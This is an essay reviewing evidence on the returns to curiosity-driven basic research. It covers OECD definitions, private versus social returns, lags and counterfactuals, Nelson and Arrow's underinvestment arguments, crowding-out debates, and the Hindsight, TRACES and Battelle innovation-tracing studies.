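# Evidence on the Returns to Curiosity-Driven Basic Research

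## What basic research is, and what a "return" on it means

Basic research aims to gain knowledge without a particular application in view. Universities do most of it, and taxpayers fund a large share. Since nobody can point to a product at the end, its supporters usually argue that research done for understanding pays off in ways nobody can predict, so governments should fund it without asking what it is for. *U.S. is likely to lose its edge in scientific research* (de Vries, 2026), a newspaper opinion piece, makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that without taxpayer-funded, curiosity-driven research, "none of the modern world would exist".

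People now make the same argument for ambitious interpretability, the attempt to fully understand how neural networks (the programs behind modern AI) compute what they do. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs". When a research team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was retreating from the goal of full understanding, a reader objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples.

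The argument bundles together four claims:

1. Basic research has a high return.
2. Nobody can foresee its uses.
3. Choosing projects by their expected use would therefore do worse than letting researchers follow their curiosity.
4. What held for past science will hold for a new field.

It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others. Research could earn a high return even if everyone foresaw its uses, but then funders would no longer have that reason to ignore usefulness when choosing projects. Unpredictability doesn't settle how a funder should choose either. An oil company cannot know which well will strike oil, but it still does better to drill where the geology looks promising than to drill at random. Finding out whether science is like that requires comparing projects that funders picked for their use with projects that researchers picked for their interest. Even a careful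 measurement of the return on basic research doesn't make that comparison. Applying results from old fields to new ones also needs separate evidence, because the famous successes come mostly from sciences that had decades to find a use.

### The official categories

Most national figures on research follow the definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), a guide for statisticians. The definitions have barely changed in half a century. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products or processes, and produces some further knowledge along the way.

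In an example from the OECD, studying a class of polymerisation reactions, in which small molecules join into long chains, is basic research. Trying to tune one of those reactions to produce a plastic with certain mechanical properties is applied research. Scaling up the tuned reaction and finding ways to manufacture the plastic is development.

The same people in the same laboratory may do all three, and some projects fit more than one category, such as the search for a treatment during an epidemic. The categories differ in the use that researchers expect for their results. To classify a project, the OECD suggests asking how soon and how widely the results could be applied. It also acknowledges that researchers may not know about potential applications when they fill in the questionnaire. Official tables therefore list research as "basic" according to the purpose somebody reported at the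 time, whether or not the work turned out to be useful.

People who campaign for science funding use the term "basic research" more loosely, and tend to apply it after the fact. Pielke (2012), in *The Origins of "Basic Research"*, examined the example of Google, which the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and a congressman had just cited as basic research that paid off. He found that the original description of the 1994 government project behind the search engine included a promise of technology that would work in an "economically viable fashion". The researchers may well have been curious, but they also had a commercial use in mind.

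### Basic research that somebody ordered

"Basic" describes how far research is from a use, while "curiosity-driven" describes who chose the question, though people usually use the terms as synonyms in speeches. A sponsor can therefore order basic research. The OECD's manual gives the example of research on energy saving, which counts as basic if it has no specific use in view, even though somebody chose the area in order to save energy. The manual calls this "oriented" basic research and reserves "pure" basic research for work that seeks no economic or social benefit. Conversely, a researcher with complete freedom may choose an applied problem.

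Most statistics record only whether research is basic. For example, *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) reports spending on basic research by Britain's research councils, the public bodies that award grants. It rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99, or from 42 to 61 per cent of the councils' civil research and development. These figures don't show whether the councils or the scientists set the questions.

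UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* are an exception, also British. From April 2026, the country's main public research funder gives curiosity-driven research its own heading, which covers grants for projects that applicants propose themselves and block grants that English universities may spend as they see fit. UKRI allocates about £14 billion of a £38.6 billion settlement to this heading, and £8 billion to research on national and societal priorities. The heading shows who chose the question, but it does not match "basic" either, because nothing in its description keeps an applicant from proposing applied work.

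The definition matters for the four claims because a study that finds a high return on "basic research" may have measured research that a defence ministry or a health agency directed at its own problems. That result would be in tension with the advice to stop asking about use. People have long been dissatisfied with the categories but have not agreed on a replacement. The journal *Issues in Science and Technology* has published an essay titled *RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy*, and in September 2026 it ran a forum, *What Kind of Research Do You Do?*, on another proposed classification for funders.

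### Return, lag and counterfactual

"Return" has several meanings, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a chemical company spends $1 million on each of ten studies of polymerisation. Nine produce nothing useful. The tenth finds a cheaper way to make a plastic, which saves the company $1 million a year permanently, starting the following year. Competitors who copy the method and customers who pay lower prices together gain another $3 million a year.

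The **private return** is the yearly gain per dollar to whoever paid for the research. Here the funder gains $1 million a year on the $10 million cost of all ten studies, a return of 10 per cent. The **social return** counts everyone's gain, $4 million a year, so it is 40 per cent. The difference is spillovers, benefits to people who did not pay. Counting only the cost of the study that worked would raise the social return to 400 per cent.

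Now the company spends another $10 million on ten more studies, and these add only $1 million a year to society's gains. The **average return** to society on the whole $20 million is $5 million a year, or 25 per cent. The **marginal return**, the return on the latest dollars, is 10 per cent. A government deciding whether to raise its research budget needs the marginal return, which can be low even when the average is high. Marginal returns usually fall because funders pick the best projects first. But if, as some hold, nobody can tell which projects will prove useful, funders cannot have done that, and the next ten studies should do about as well as the first ten, at least until able researchers run short.

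The **lag** is the time between the research and its use. The 40 per cent assumed that the gains began the next year. Suppose instead that they begin seventeen years later than that, which is about the lag that Grant and colleagues found between research and the advances in newborn intensive care that drew on it. The social return on the first $10 million is then the interest rate *r* at which the delayed gains are worth exactly what the research cost (in millions of dollars):

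10 = 4 / [*r* × (1 + *r*)¹⁷]

The return is then roughly 9 per cent. The discovery and its yearly gains are unchanged, but the delay has cut the return by more than three quarters. Any estimate is therefore sensitive to the assumed lag, and actual lags are hard to observe.

The **counterfactual** is what would have happened otherwise. If a laboratory abroad would have published the same discovery five years after the company did, the company's research gave the world only five years of gains, worth $20 million in all, rather than the permanent gains assumed in the earlier calculation. With the seventeen-year delay still in place, the return drops to about 3.5 per cent. A second counterfactual is what the money would have earned elsewhere. If $10 million of directed research would have earned 6 per cent, society did worse by paying for these studies, even though they made a positive return.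 The claim that choosing research by its expected use does worse depends on this second counterfactual, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe the projects that went unfunded.

### Vannevar Bush and the linear model

Between the world wars, scientists in Britain and the United States asked for public money for "pure" research and, according to Pielke, got little. *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) made the version of the argument that succeeded. Vannevar Bush had directed American wartime research, and President Roosevelt had asked him how to apply its lessons in peacetime. According to the political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, scientists wanted to keep the government's money but reduce its control, and the report was meant to secure both. Bush's vocabulary was also tactical, as he recalled in his memoirs that with members of Congress it was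 wise to say "basic" rather than "fundamental".

All four claims already appear in Bush's report. He wrote that basic research supplies "scientific capital" and is "the pacemaker of technological progress", in a passage reprinted by NSF (2023), the American agency that grew out of the report. He argued that some basic studies are certain to yield something highly useful, though nobody can predict which, and that progress on a broad front comes from "the free play of free intellects", working on subjects of their own choice. Since medical discoveries had often come from "remote and unexpected sources", he thought it certain that they would continue to do so. His evidence was a set of examples, including penicillin and radar. The penicillin example also supports government-coordinated development, which Bush credited with making the drug available in time for the troops.

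Policymakers came to read the report through what people now call the linear model, in which basic research comes first, followed by applied research and development, and then production. Godin noted in *The Linear model of innovation* (2006) that nobody had ever documented the model's exact origin, and in a UNU-MERIT talk, *The Linear Model of Innovation*, he attributed its survival partly to official statistics. The OECD lists its three categories in that order but warns that they are not a sequence. The standard objection to the model, which Stokes made best known, is that much fundamental science began with a practical problem. Louis Pasteur helped found microbiology while working on spoiled wine and sick sheep, and Stokes argued that Pasteur's mature work was both thoroughly basic and thoroughly applied. Sometimes the technology comes before the science. Irving Langmuir became fascinated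 by the surfaces of electronic components made at General Electric and worked out their physics. This work won him a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market for years.

These cases are evidence against the idea that thinking about use spoils research, and so against the advice to ignore use when choosing projects. They don't show how large the return on research is. They are also hand-picked, as Bush's were, so they don't show how often work on practical problems leads to deep science rather than only to practical improvements.

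Stokes also questioned whether the country that pays for basic research gets the returns. Bush warned that a nation relying on others for its basic science would progress slowly in industry, but his report also observed that American industry had advanced in the nineteenth century by building largely on European discoveries. Stokes pointed out that Japan later did much the same with American and European discoveries. Like the chemical company with its cheaper plastic, a country can pay the whole cost of a discovery while most of the gain goes to others.

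## Why companies are expected to underinvest in basic research

A company whose research would return 10 per cent to itself and 40 per cent to society may well build a new factory instead, and society loses as a result. Around 1960, Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, economists at the RAND Corporation, explained why this should happen often, and most often with basic research. Their papers gave Bush's call for public money the economic argument it had lacked. Most later writing on science funding either builds on these papers or attacks them.

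### Nelson and Arrow

In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Nelson observed that a basic discovery is often useful in many fields, whereas a company sells its products in only a few. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, give the example of Gibbs's phase rule, a result in physical chemistry that engineers have used to refine petroleum and to separate metal ores. A mining company that had paid for Gibbs's work would have earned nothing from the refineries. Nelson also stressed that nobody can predict whether, when or where a basic result will be useful.

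Richard Nelson concluded that companies with a broad range of technologies would do more basic research, since they have a better chance of using what they discover. His example was Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no practical objective because it believed any breakthrough in that new field would probably be worth something to the company. The work led to nylon. Akcigit and colleagues found the same pattern in French data from 2000 to 2006, where companies active in more industries put proportionally more into basic research.

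Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated the product of all research as information, which is expensive to produce and often very cheap to pass on. Once information exists, society does best if everyone who can use it gets it free. But a company that gives its results away earns nothing from them to cover the research, and if it charges, some people who could have used the information go without.

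Charging for information is also difficult. Any buyer can reproduce it and pass it on. Using it in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Buyers can't judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and then they have no reason to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. The finding would benefit everyone who uses the metal for that property, as well as an inventor who goes on to test chemically related metals. A patent law that made all of them pay would be too complicated to manage.

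Risk is another reason to expect underinvestment. Researchers can never fully predict what a given amount of spending will produce, so a cautious company will turn down some projects that are worth doing on average. Insurance normally covers such risks, but an insurer that paid out whenever a project failed would weaken the incentive to succeed, much as fire insurance can make people careless about fire. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

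These problems are worse for basic research, because its results are used mainly in further research. Their value is more uncertain, and they are harder to charge for. A company can usually profit from them only by keeping others from using them in their own research, which slows invention overall. Arrow therefore expected companies to spend too little on research "as compared with an ideal", with a larger shortfall for more basic research.

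### Five firms and one discovery

Suppose a piece of research costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of five firms. The firms together would gain 15, so the research is worth doing. But a firm that paid for it alone would spend 10 to get 3, so none pays.

Now suppose the discovery mostly concerns a product that one firm dominates, and that this firm captures 80 per cent of the total benefit of 15, or 12. It pays the research cost of 10 and comes out 2 ahead, while the other four firms share a benefit of 3 without paying anything. Society loses nothing from these spillovers, because the research still happens. The firm needs only two-thirds of the total to break even. Companies leave worthwhile research undone only when the total benefit exceeds the cost but no single firm's share does, so spillovers alone are not evidence of underinvestment.

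A patent can turn the first case into something like the second. If the discoverer can charge each of the other four firms a fee of 2, it earns 3 + 8 = 11 and the research pays. But a sixth firm, to which the discovery is worth only 1, will not pay the fee, and society loses a benefit that would have cost nothing to provide. In Nelson (2006), *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson acknowledged that he had been wrong to assume in 1959 that nobody could patent the results of basic research, since the patent office was granting patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. (In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented.) He still thought such patents harmful, because some owners had used them to keep competing researchers out.

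Arrow showed that even a perfect patent does not let an inventor collect the full benefit of a radical invention. Suppose a competitive industry makes a product for 10 a unit and sells 2 units at that price, and customers buy one more unit each time the price drops by 1. If an inventor finds a way to make it for 9, the inventor can charge a royalty of 1 a unit, the price stays at 10, and the whole benefit goes to the inventor. If the inventor instead finds a way to make it for 4, the most profitable royalty is 4 a unit, which lowers the price to 8. Customers then buy 4 units and the inventor earns 16, but customers also gain 6 from the lower price, which the inventor cannot collect. If the invention cost 18 to find, nobody would look for it, even though it would be worth 22 to society.

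### Why firms do basic research anyway

Companies do more basic research than this argument suggests. In the mid-1990s they produced about 9 per cent of American journal papers, according to Keith Pavitt's *National policies for technical change* (1996). Some large European and Japanese chemical and electronics firms each published 200 to 500 papers a year, as many as a medium-sized university.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg examined why companies fund basic research in a 1990 paper, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, reprinted as Rosenberg (2009). Sources other than the federal government were then funding about a third of basic research in the United States. AcaWiki's summary of the paper lists several explanations. Established companies can wait a long time for a return. Some set out to solve an applied problem and stumbled on a basic discovery, which in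 a few cases won a Nobel Prize. Others do research to stay in touch with scientists in their field, or to convince government buyers that they are competent. Akcigit and colleagues quote Rosenberg on Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who did astrophysics at Bell Labs because it was relevant to microwave transmission and communication satellites.

Nelson's response to the puzzle was that the existence of basic research in industrial laboratories "is itself evidence that we should increase our expenditure on basic research". *Innovative Economic Growth* (Kealey and Ricketts, 2020), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes this line as an example of economists turning private success into a case for government spending. But the argument behind it is sensible. A profit-seeking company will do basic research only if it expects to earn at least as much from it as from its other investments.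 If the research also benefits outsiders, and the other investments mostly don't, then research benefits society more than those investments do, and society would gain by moving money into it.

Some items on Rosenberg's list weaken that inference. When a company does research to impress a government buyer, it may win a contract that would otherwise have gone to a rival, which benefits the company but may not benefit society.

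Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, developed a theory from another of the motives, assuming that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In the five-firm example, suppose that the scientists who carry out the project also become able to use outside discoveries worth 8 to their firm. The project now brings the firm 3 + 8 = 11, which makes it profitable. Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers within an industry may therefore raise its research spending, whereas the traditional theory predicted that they would lower it. Their statistical results supported the idea that ease of learning affects how firms' research spending responds to other conditions.

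This result is for research and development as a whole, so it may not carry over fully to basic research. Even if it does, it removes only part of the problem, because a firm that does research in order to learn from others still has no reason to count what others learn from it.

### Trained people

Pavitt doubted that useful information was the main product of basic research, and he called the case for subsidy that rests on it "a weak one". References to scientific journals made up only about 7 per cent of all citations in American patents granted in 1994. University research made up about 17 per cent of all research and development, and Pavitt put its contribution to patented inventions at less than a third of what that share would suggest. Citations are a crude measure, since one paper may matter more to an invention than ten earlier patents. But when researchers asked companies what they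 got from basic research, the companies also valued trained researchers, instruments and techniques, background know-how and contacts more than discoveries.

On this view, companies underinvest in training researchers because a scientist they train may leave for a competitor the following year, before they have recovered the cost. Pavitt considered this the most important justification for public funding.

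Training also affects who benefits from research. Stokes cited Japan as a modern example of a country that grew on other people's discoveries, but Pavitt argued that Japan had not had a free ride, because nearly all the researchers in its companies had trained at Japanese universities at Japanese expense. Skilled people mostly stay near where they trained, so much of the benefit stays in the country that paid. However, training does not obviously require researchers to choose their own questions, since a student can learn the same techniques on a problem that a sponsor picked. Pavitt did note that many successful British firms had advised their government to let universities concentrate on long-term academic research.

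### Does public money replace private money?

Public funding adds no research if companies would have paid for the same work anyway, unless they spend the savings on other research. When one firm captures 12 from research that costs 10, a public grant of 10 only saves the firm money it would have spent. When each firm captures only 3, the same grant pays for research that no firm would have done. How much public funding displaces private funding therefore depends on which projects the government picks, and displacement should be greatest for projects closest to being profitable.

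Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, thinks public research funding generally displaces private funding. In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) he proposed that countries spend more on research as they get richer, and that public funding of civilian research reduces private funding by more than the government puts in. Among other evidence, he compared Japan, where the state funded little civilian research, with Britain, where it funded a lot. Japan spent a larger share of its income on civilian research and had more competitive high-tech industries. Kealey and Ricketts add that Britain and the United States became the richest countries in the world while their governments left science largely to the market, and that France and Germany, whose governments funded research, stayed behind them until at least 1939.

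Kealey and Ricketts also offer a theory of why the market supported research without government. Much scientific knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing research and not just by reading. Only active researchers can use what others find, so firms must contribute to benefit. In the five-firm example, each firm could put in 2 and get back 3, and the research would happen without any government. The arrangement fails if outsiders can get the 3 without contributing. Kealey and Ricketts cite studies suggesting that companies do often trade knowledge. In one survey, ten out of eleven American steel companies regularly exchanged proprietary information, and firms in another traced 23 per cent of their important innovations to exchanges with rivals.

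Steelmakers trading practical know-how are not doing basic research, though, and a firm can more easily refuse to trade with a rival than stop it from reading a journal. Kealey and Ricketts say their theory does not prove that markets produce the best amount of research, and they accept that the market will fail in some areas, such as rare diseases.

Economists of science mostly rejected Kealey's book. The review *From Market Magic to Calypso Science Policy* accused him of distorting economic history and misusing statistics. Nelson's review, *A Science Funding Contrarian* in *Issues in Science and Technology* (1997), was more sympathetic in places. Nelson agreed that governments had usually failed when they tried to create particular commercial technologies, and that the linear model described most fields poorly. But he argued that public research on practical problems had paid off enormously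 in agriculture, and that drug companies relied heavily on publicly funded biology. He also blamed the decline of basic research at large electronics companies on global competition, which had made it easier for rivals to profit from findings the companies couldn't keep to themselves.

Kealey's comparison between Britain and Japan is weak evidence because the two countries differed in many other ways. Pavitt attributed much of the difference in corporate research spending between countries to how companies are owned and financed. In one matched sample from the 1980s, British firms paid out two to three times as large a share of their earnings in dividends as German firms did. Pavitt traced the contrast between British and German firms back to at least the start of the twentieth century, before the war that, according to Kealey and Ricketts, pushed the British government into funding science.

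Arora, Belenzon and colleagues give Kealey somewhat better support in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*. They argue that American companies built research laboratories between the world wars because science was opening up opportunities that the country's universities were too underdeveloped to pursue. This is consistent with companies doing more research where public institutions are weak, but it does not show that they cut their research by as much as public funding increases. Akcigit and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from their model of the French economy, in which public research makes private research more productive and so encourages companies to do more of it. This result depends on the model, since they did not observe what companies did when a public budget changed.

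Kealey has also argued that charities could take the government's place. In *Replies on Public Goods and Crowding Out* (Cato Unbound, 2013), he accepted that society cannot leave research to profit-seeking companies alone, but thought foundations could cover most or all of the rest. *Why Philanthropy Comes Up Short* (Cato Unbound, 2013) pointed out in reply that foundations depend on income from their endowments, and that many large ones cancelled commitments or stopped making grants in the recession after 2008.

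### How much money, and for which research

Arrow compared real companies with an ideal economy. The economist Harold Demsetz objected in 1969 that the proper comparison is between real institutions, and he named this mistake the "nirvana approach" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2016). Even if companies spend less than would be ideal, a government would not necessarily do better, because governments make mistakes too. Arrow knew this, and cited a RAND colleague, Charles Hitch, who believed that government agencies centralised decisions too much and were biased against risky inventions.

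Companies can also spend too much on some research. One reason, identified by Hirshleifer (1971), is that people can profit from knowing something before others do. A firm that learns early that a cheap plastic will replace copper pipes can sell its copper before the price drops. Its profit is the buyer's loss, so the knowledge is worth more to the firm than to society. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, companies may do too much or too little of either basic or applied research, depending on the parameter values. Their estimates for France pointed to too much applied and too little basic research, with companies ignoring 68 per cent of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries.

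The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) considered several serious theoretical objections to public support and still concluded that private spending alone would be too low. Theory can't support a stronger conclusion than that, and the conclusion only describes what would happen without public funding. Governments already spend a great deal on basic research, which may be enough to close the gap or even more than enough. The marginal return on public money could then be low, even though companies would still refuse to fund the next project.

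Arrow's rule was to spend on research until the next dollar does as much good there as it would elsewhere, but he doubted that anyone could apply it directly. He wrote that probably the best one could hope for was to estimate past rates of return and adjust spending accordingly, which means using an average instead of the marginal return the rule requires. Nelson later came to think that the uncertainty was deeper than he and Arrow had allowed, because the people involved often hadn't imagined the path research eventually took, let alone put a probability on it. According to an essay published by BBVA OpenMind, the likelihood of unexpected benefits does little to help a government decide how large its science budget should be.

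The argument for public funding also doesn't favour research that scientists choose for themselves. A company has trouble profiting from a result that others can use, no matter who chose the question. In 1959 Nelson still partly believed that basic researchers work with little interest in applications. He changed his mind after studying the origins of the transistor, and by 2006 he thought that most modern science, including most of what universities do, belonged to fields that exist to solve practical problems.

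Arrow thought it important to start with a wide variety of research projects when little is known about which will succeed, and to gradually drop the less promising ones as results come in. Funders could get that variety by letting scientists follow their curiosity, or by paying several teams to attack one practical problem in different ways. To support the value of parallel projects, Arrow cited work on managing research and development by Burton Klein, who led the RAND research group.

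## Tracing innovations back to research: TRACES and the Battelle study

One way to judge what research has been worth is to start from something useful and trace it back to the research behind it. In the 1960s the US Defense Department did this for 20 weapon systems in a study called Project Hindsight. Its researchers looked back about 20 years from each weapon and counted 710 "research events", each a new idea together with the first work that tested it. They credited only a handful of these events to basic science. This was awkward for the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research, and in 1967 it commissioned its own study. The result was the IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968).

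The IIT team picked five innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, which traps reactive molecules in a frozen gas so chemists can study them. For each one they drew a "tracing", a chart of the research that led to it, starting as early as the 1850s and ending when the innovation appeared.

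The team sorted the events into three kinds. Nonmission research seeks knowledge "without special regard for its application". Mission-oriented research gathers information for a specific application, before anyone designs a prototype. Development and application covers the prototypes and engineering for a product meant for sale.

About 70 per cent of the events were nonmission research, 20 per cent mission-oriented research and 10 per cent development. Nonmission events were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Mission-oriented events peaked only about a decade before it, according to Kostoff's 1995 review, *Federal Research Impact Assessment*. The IIT Research Institute concluded that in all five cases "nonmission research provided the origins from which science and technology could advance". It also compared nonmission research to a fund that society builds up and later draws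 on, much like Bush's "scientific capital".

### Ferrites, and a recount

Magnetic ferrites are ceramics made mostly of iron oxide. Their tracing begins in 1895 with crystal chemistry, the study of how atoms arrange themselves in solids. It continues through magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications, sometimes with gaps of many years, and includes work at industrial and public laboratories around the world. Events cluster in the 1930s, when researchers developed several kinds of ferrite, including the "square-loop" kind. A small ring of square-loop ferrite stays magnetised in one direction until a strong enough current flips it, so it can store a 0 or a 1. The tracing ends in the early 1950s, when ferrites were first used commercially, in computers.

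A 20-year window ending at that point would begin in the early 1930s. It would include the burst of work on ferrites but miss the crystal chemistry and the earlier magnetic theory. Anyone who read only that part of the chart would probably conclude that ferrites came from people trying to make better magnetic materials.

The same recount can be done for all five innovations together, because the IIT team plotted how much of each kind of research was complete over time. Thirty years before the innovation, researchers had done 30 per cent of the nonmission work and 22 per cent of the mission-oriented work. Twenty years before, the figures were 70 and 38 per cent, and ten years before, 85 and 62 per cent. The table below applies these percentages to a typical 100 events. It assumes that all the development work happened in the last ten years. If some happened earlier, the nonmission share in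 the bottom row would be somewhat higher.

| Years counted before the innovation | Nonmission events | Mission-oriented events | Development events | Nonmission share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| Last 30 | 49 | 16 | 10 | about two-thirds |
| Last 20 | 21 | 12 | 10 | just under half |
| Last 10 | 11 | 8 | 10 | a little over a third |

A 20-year window therefore cuts the nonmission share from 70 per cent to just under half. Most of the drop comes from excluding the decade between 30 and 20 years before the innovation, which contains 40 per cent of all nonmission events. Hindsight's window left out this decade, in which the IIT team found the most nonmission research.

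Hindsight's early critics had complained that 20 years was too short, and the recount shows that they were partly right. But a nonmission share of just under half is still far higher than Hindsight's handful of events in 710. If the window were the only difference between the studies, Hindsight's researchers should have found hundreds of nonmission events. On these figures, the shorter window accounts for roughly a third of the gap, so something else must account for the rest.

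### Battelle and the decisive event

Both studies gave every event equal weight, so the transistor added no more to Hindsight's total than a modest improvement to an alloy would have. Basic research could therefore be rare among the contributions to a weapon and still be important. Such a count can also overstate the importance of basic research, since a long list of minor nonmission findings would raise the total.

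In 1973 the Battelle laboratories in Columbus, Ohio, tried to deal with the problem in a follow-up to TRACES, also for the National Science Foundation. Battelle studied ten innovations. Three came from TRACES (ferrites, the video tape recorder and the contraceptive pill), and the others included the heart pacemaker, hybrid corn and electrophotography, the process behind photocopiers. The researchers called an event "significant" if it was an important activity in the innovation's history, and "decisive" if it also gave the innovation a major and essential push. They then looked at what had influenced the decisive events.

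Kostoff lists the factors that Battelle identified, including a "technical entrepreneur" who drove the innovation forward, early recognition of a need, money from the government or elsewhere, and an unplanned coming together of separate technologies. Most of the innovations began outside the organisation that developed them, and every one needed further inventions before customers would accept the product.

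The unplanned combinations support the claim that nobody can foresee the uses of research. But some of the combinations in Battelle's cases were planned, and early recognition of a need is hard to reconcile with the advice that researchers ignore possible uses. The two findings may apply to different stages. A chemist may not know what a reaction is useful for, while an engineer twenty years later knows what problem it has to solve.

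A study by the National Research Council's Materials Advisory Board fits this reading. Price (1968), in *Scientific Research and Innovation*, described it at a chemical industry symposium. Panel members each chose a case in which they believed that contact between scientists and engineers had produced an important technology, so the sample was tilted towards cases where science mattered. In nine of the ten cases, the explicit recognition of an important need was a major factor in bringing scientists and engineers together. Basic research seldom created an opportunity that somebody quickly took up. More often, someone with an urgent problem looked for a solution in existing science. The need rarely prompted the research that met it, because in most cases the science already existed.

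This is some of the best evidence in the tracing literature for doing research before anyone has a use for it, because an engineer with an urgent problem can only search the knowledge that exists at the time. It is much weaker evidence about how to choose that research, since a sponsor interested in magnetic materials could have built up the same knowledge as a curious physicist.

Kostoff went further and argued that the pool of knowledge, not the entrepreneur, sets the pace of innovation. Once the knowledge exists, he reasoned, many people can exploit it, so any one entrepreneur can speed things up only a little. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning, perhaps many people could have made the discoveries too. Battelle's charts can't show whether only one laboratory would have made a discovery or several were about to make it.

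### Why the two counts disagree

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers classified events. Hindsight's staff worked from a detailed list of what counted as science, technology or engineering. In TRACES, a separate team classified the events for each innovation, working independently and without such detailed guidance. Developing a new material was technology under Hindsight's rules, but a TRACES team could call it nonmission research if nobody at the time had a specific application in mind. This difference could matter a good deal for the ferrites tracing, which peaks with the development of new materials.

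Hindsight's definition of an event had the opposite bias. An event required an idea and follow-up work that tested it, and in practice the researchers looked for ideas that engineers had applied. They could easily miss a theory that shaped how people thought about a problem but did not lead directly to a component. Price objected to the method for a related reason. Technology mostly grows out of earlier technology, so anyone who looks for the origin of a technical advance will usually find an engineer. That engineer may have learned the physics at university or telephoned a physicist the week before, but the count would include neither. Price's objection is sound, though he had an interest in the matter because he was on leave from running the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

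The choice of innovations probably matters more than the classification. Hindsight's teams counted only what was new compared with the equipment a weapon replaced. The IIT team chose products with no real predecessor, such as the pill, and counted everything that led up to them. Basic science looks more important in the history of a wholly new product than in that of an improved version of an old one. Most innovation is incremental, so TRACES describes a small and unusual part of it.

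The point at which researchers stopped counting has a similar effect. The IIT team stopped when the innovation appeared, whereas Hindsight's teams followed their systems through development and so counted a great deal of later engineering. The Materials Advisory Board's ten cases show how much the stopping point can matter. Basic researchers took part in most of the exchanges between science and engineering in only three of the cases. But among the exchanges up to the point of invention, more than half involved basic findings or a basic researcher.

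A rough calculation shows the combined effect of these choices. A 20-year window cuts the typical 100 events to 43, of which 21, or just under half, are nonmission. If engineers had as many new ideas after the product appeared as everyone had in the 20 years before, and none of those later ideas were nonmission research, the nonmission share would fall to about 24 per cent. If Hindsight's staff would also have filed half of the nonmission events under technology, the share would fall to about 12 per cent. These two assumptions are invented, but neither is extreme, and together with the window they would account for most of the gap between the 70 per cent in TRACES and the handful in Hindsight.

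The sponsors' interests probably also affected the results, mainly through the choice of time window, categories and innovations. The Defense Department wanted to know how to get weapons efficiently. The National Science Foundation needed a reason to keep funding nonmission research, and Hindsight's result threatened to take one away. Each sponsor had reason to be comfortable with a study design that favoured its own kind of work, though neither could change the date of a discovery. Kostoff noticed that studies of this type typically find that the sponsor was responsible for some of the critical events.

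Of these differences, the choice of innovations and the stopping point seem to matter most, followed by the window. The two studies can both be right, because a new kind of product tends to rest on decades of research done without that product in mind, while an improvement to an existing product tends to rest on recent engineering.

### Is a longer window better?

Kostoff wanted future studies to cover many decades so that they would not undervalue basic research, since some of the critical early events happened eight or nine decades before the innovation. This became a common way to settle the disagreement between the two studies, treating TRACES as the more complete version of Hindsight.

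There are two good reasons to doubt it. One is that in Hindsight's own timelines, the number of events falls steadily as one goes further back than about five years before each system. If important research lay just beyond the 20-year limit, the argument goes, the count should have been rising towards that limit. Since it was falling, 20 years looks like a reasonable place to stop for a mature technology.

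The argument is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of Hindsight's events were technology or engineering, and a falling total mostly shows that engineering work is recent. In TRACES, the two kinds of research peaked about two decades apart. A count dominated by applied work could therefore fall steadily going back through a 20-year window even if nonmission research had peaked just before the window began.

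The other reason is better. Suppose somebody had repeated Hindsight in 1967 with a 50-year window. The study would have reached some of the earliest work on engines and aircraft design, and basic science would have appeared important. Now suppose somebody repeats it 50 years later on the aircraft of that day, again with a 50-year window. The early work is now out of range. If most of the progress since 1967 has been engineering, the new study will find roughly what Hindsight found, and it will take a 100-year window to make basic science appear important again. A longer window credits the same old discoveries for more generations of aircraft.

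Nobody has run that second study, so its result is a guess. But the example shows that the two windows are useful for different questions. A long window helps to explain what made aircraft possible, while a short one helps to explain what made this year's aircraft better than the last, which is closer to what a defence ministry needs to know when it divides up next year's budget. Hindsight's researchers had suggested combining the two by applying their method in a series of historical steps, each comparing a system with its predecessor. They thought that one large step, such as comparing a military radio of 1966 with one of 1916, would be much harder because almost every part had changed.

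Long tracings also weaken the argument they are meant to support. If the typical nonmission event came about 25 years before the innovation, society waited about 25 years for a return on its money. In the earlier example of the chemical company, a 25-year delay would cut the social return from 40 per cent to about 7 per cent. TRACES is often taken as good news for basic research because it shows how much of modern technology depends on it, but the technology has to be extremely valuable to justify such a long wait. However, research can be useful before the final innovation, and a tracing that follows one product leaves out those earlier benefits.

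### What backward tracing cannot measure

A researcher can trace an innovation back to the research behind it, or trace a set of grants forward to their results. In 1995 Kostoff gave two reasons why sponsors preferred to trace backward. The data were easier to get, because hardly anyone tracked the results of research as it progressed. Sponsors also had little interest in examining research that may have produced nothing useful.

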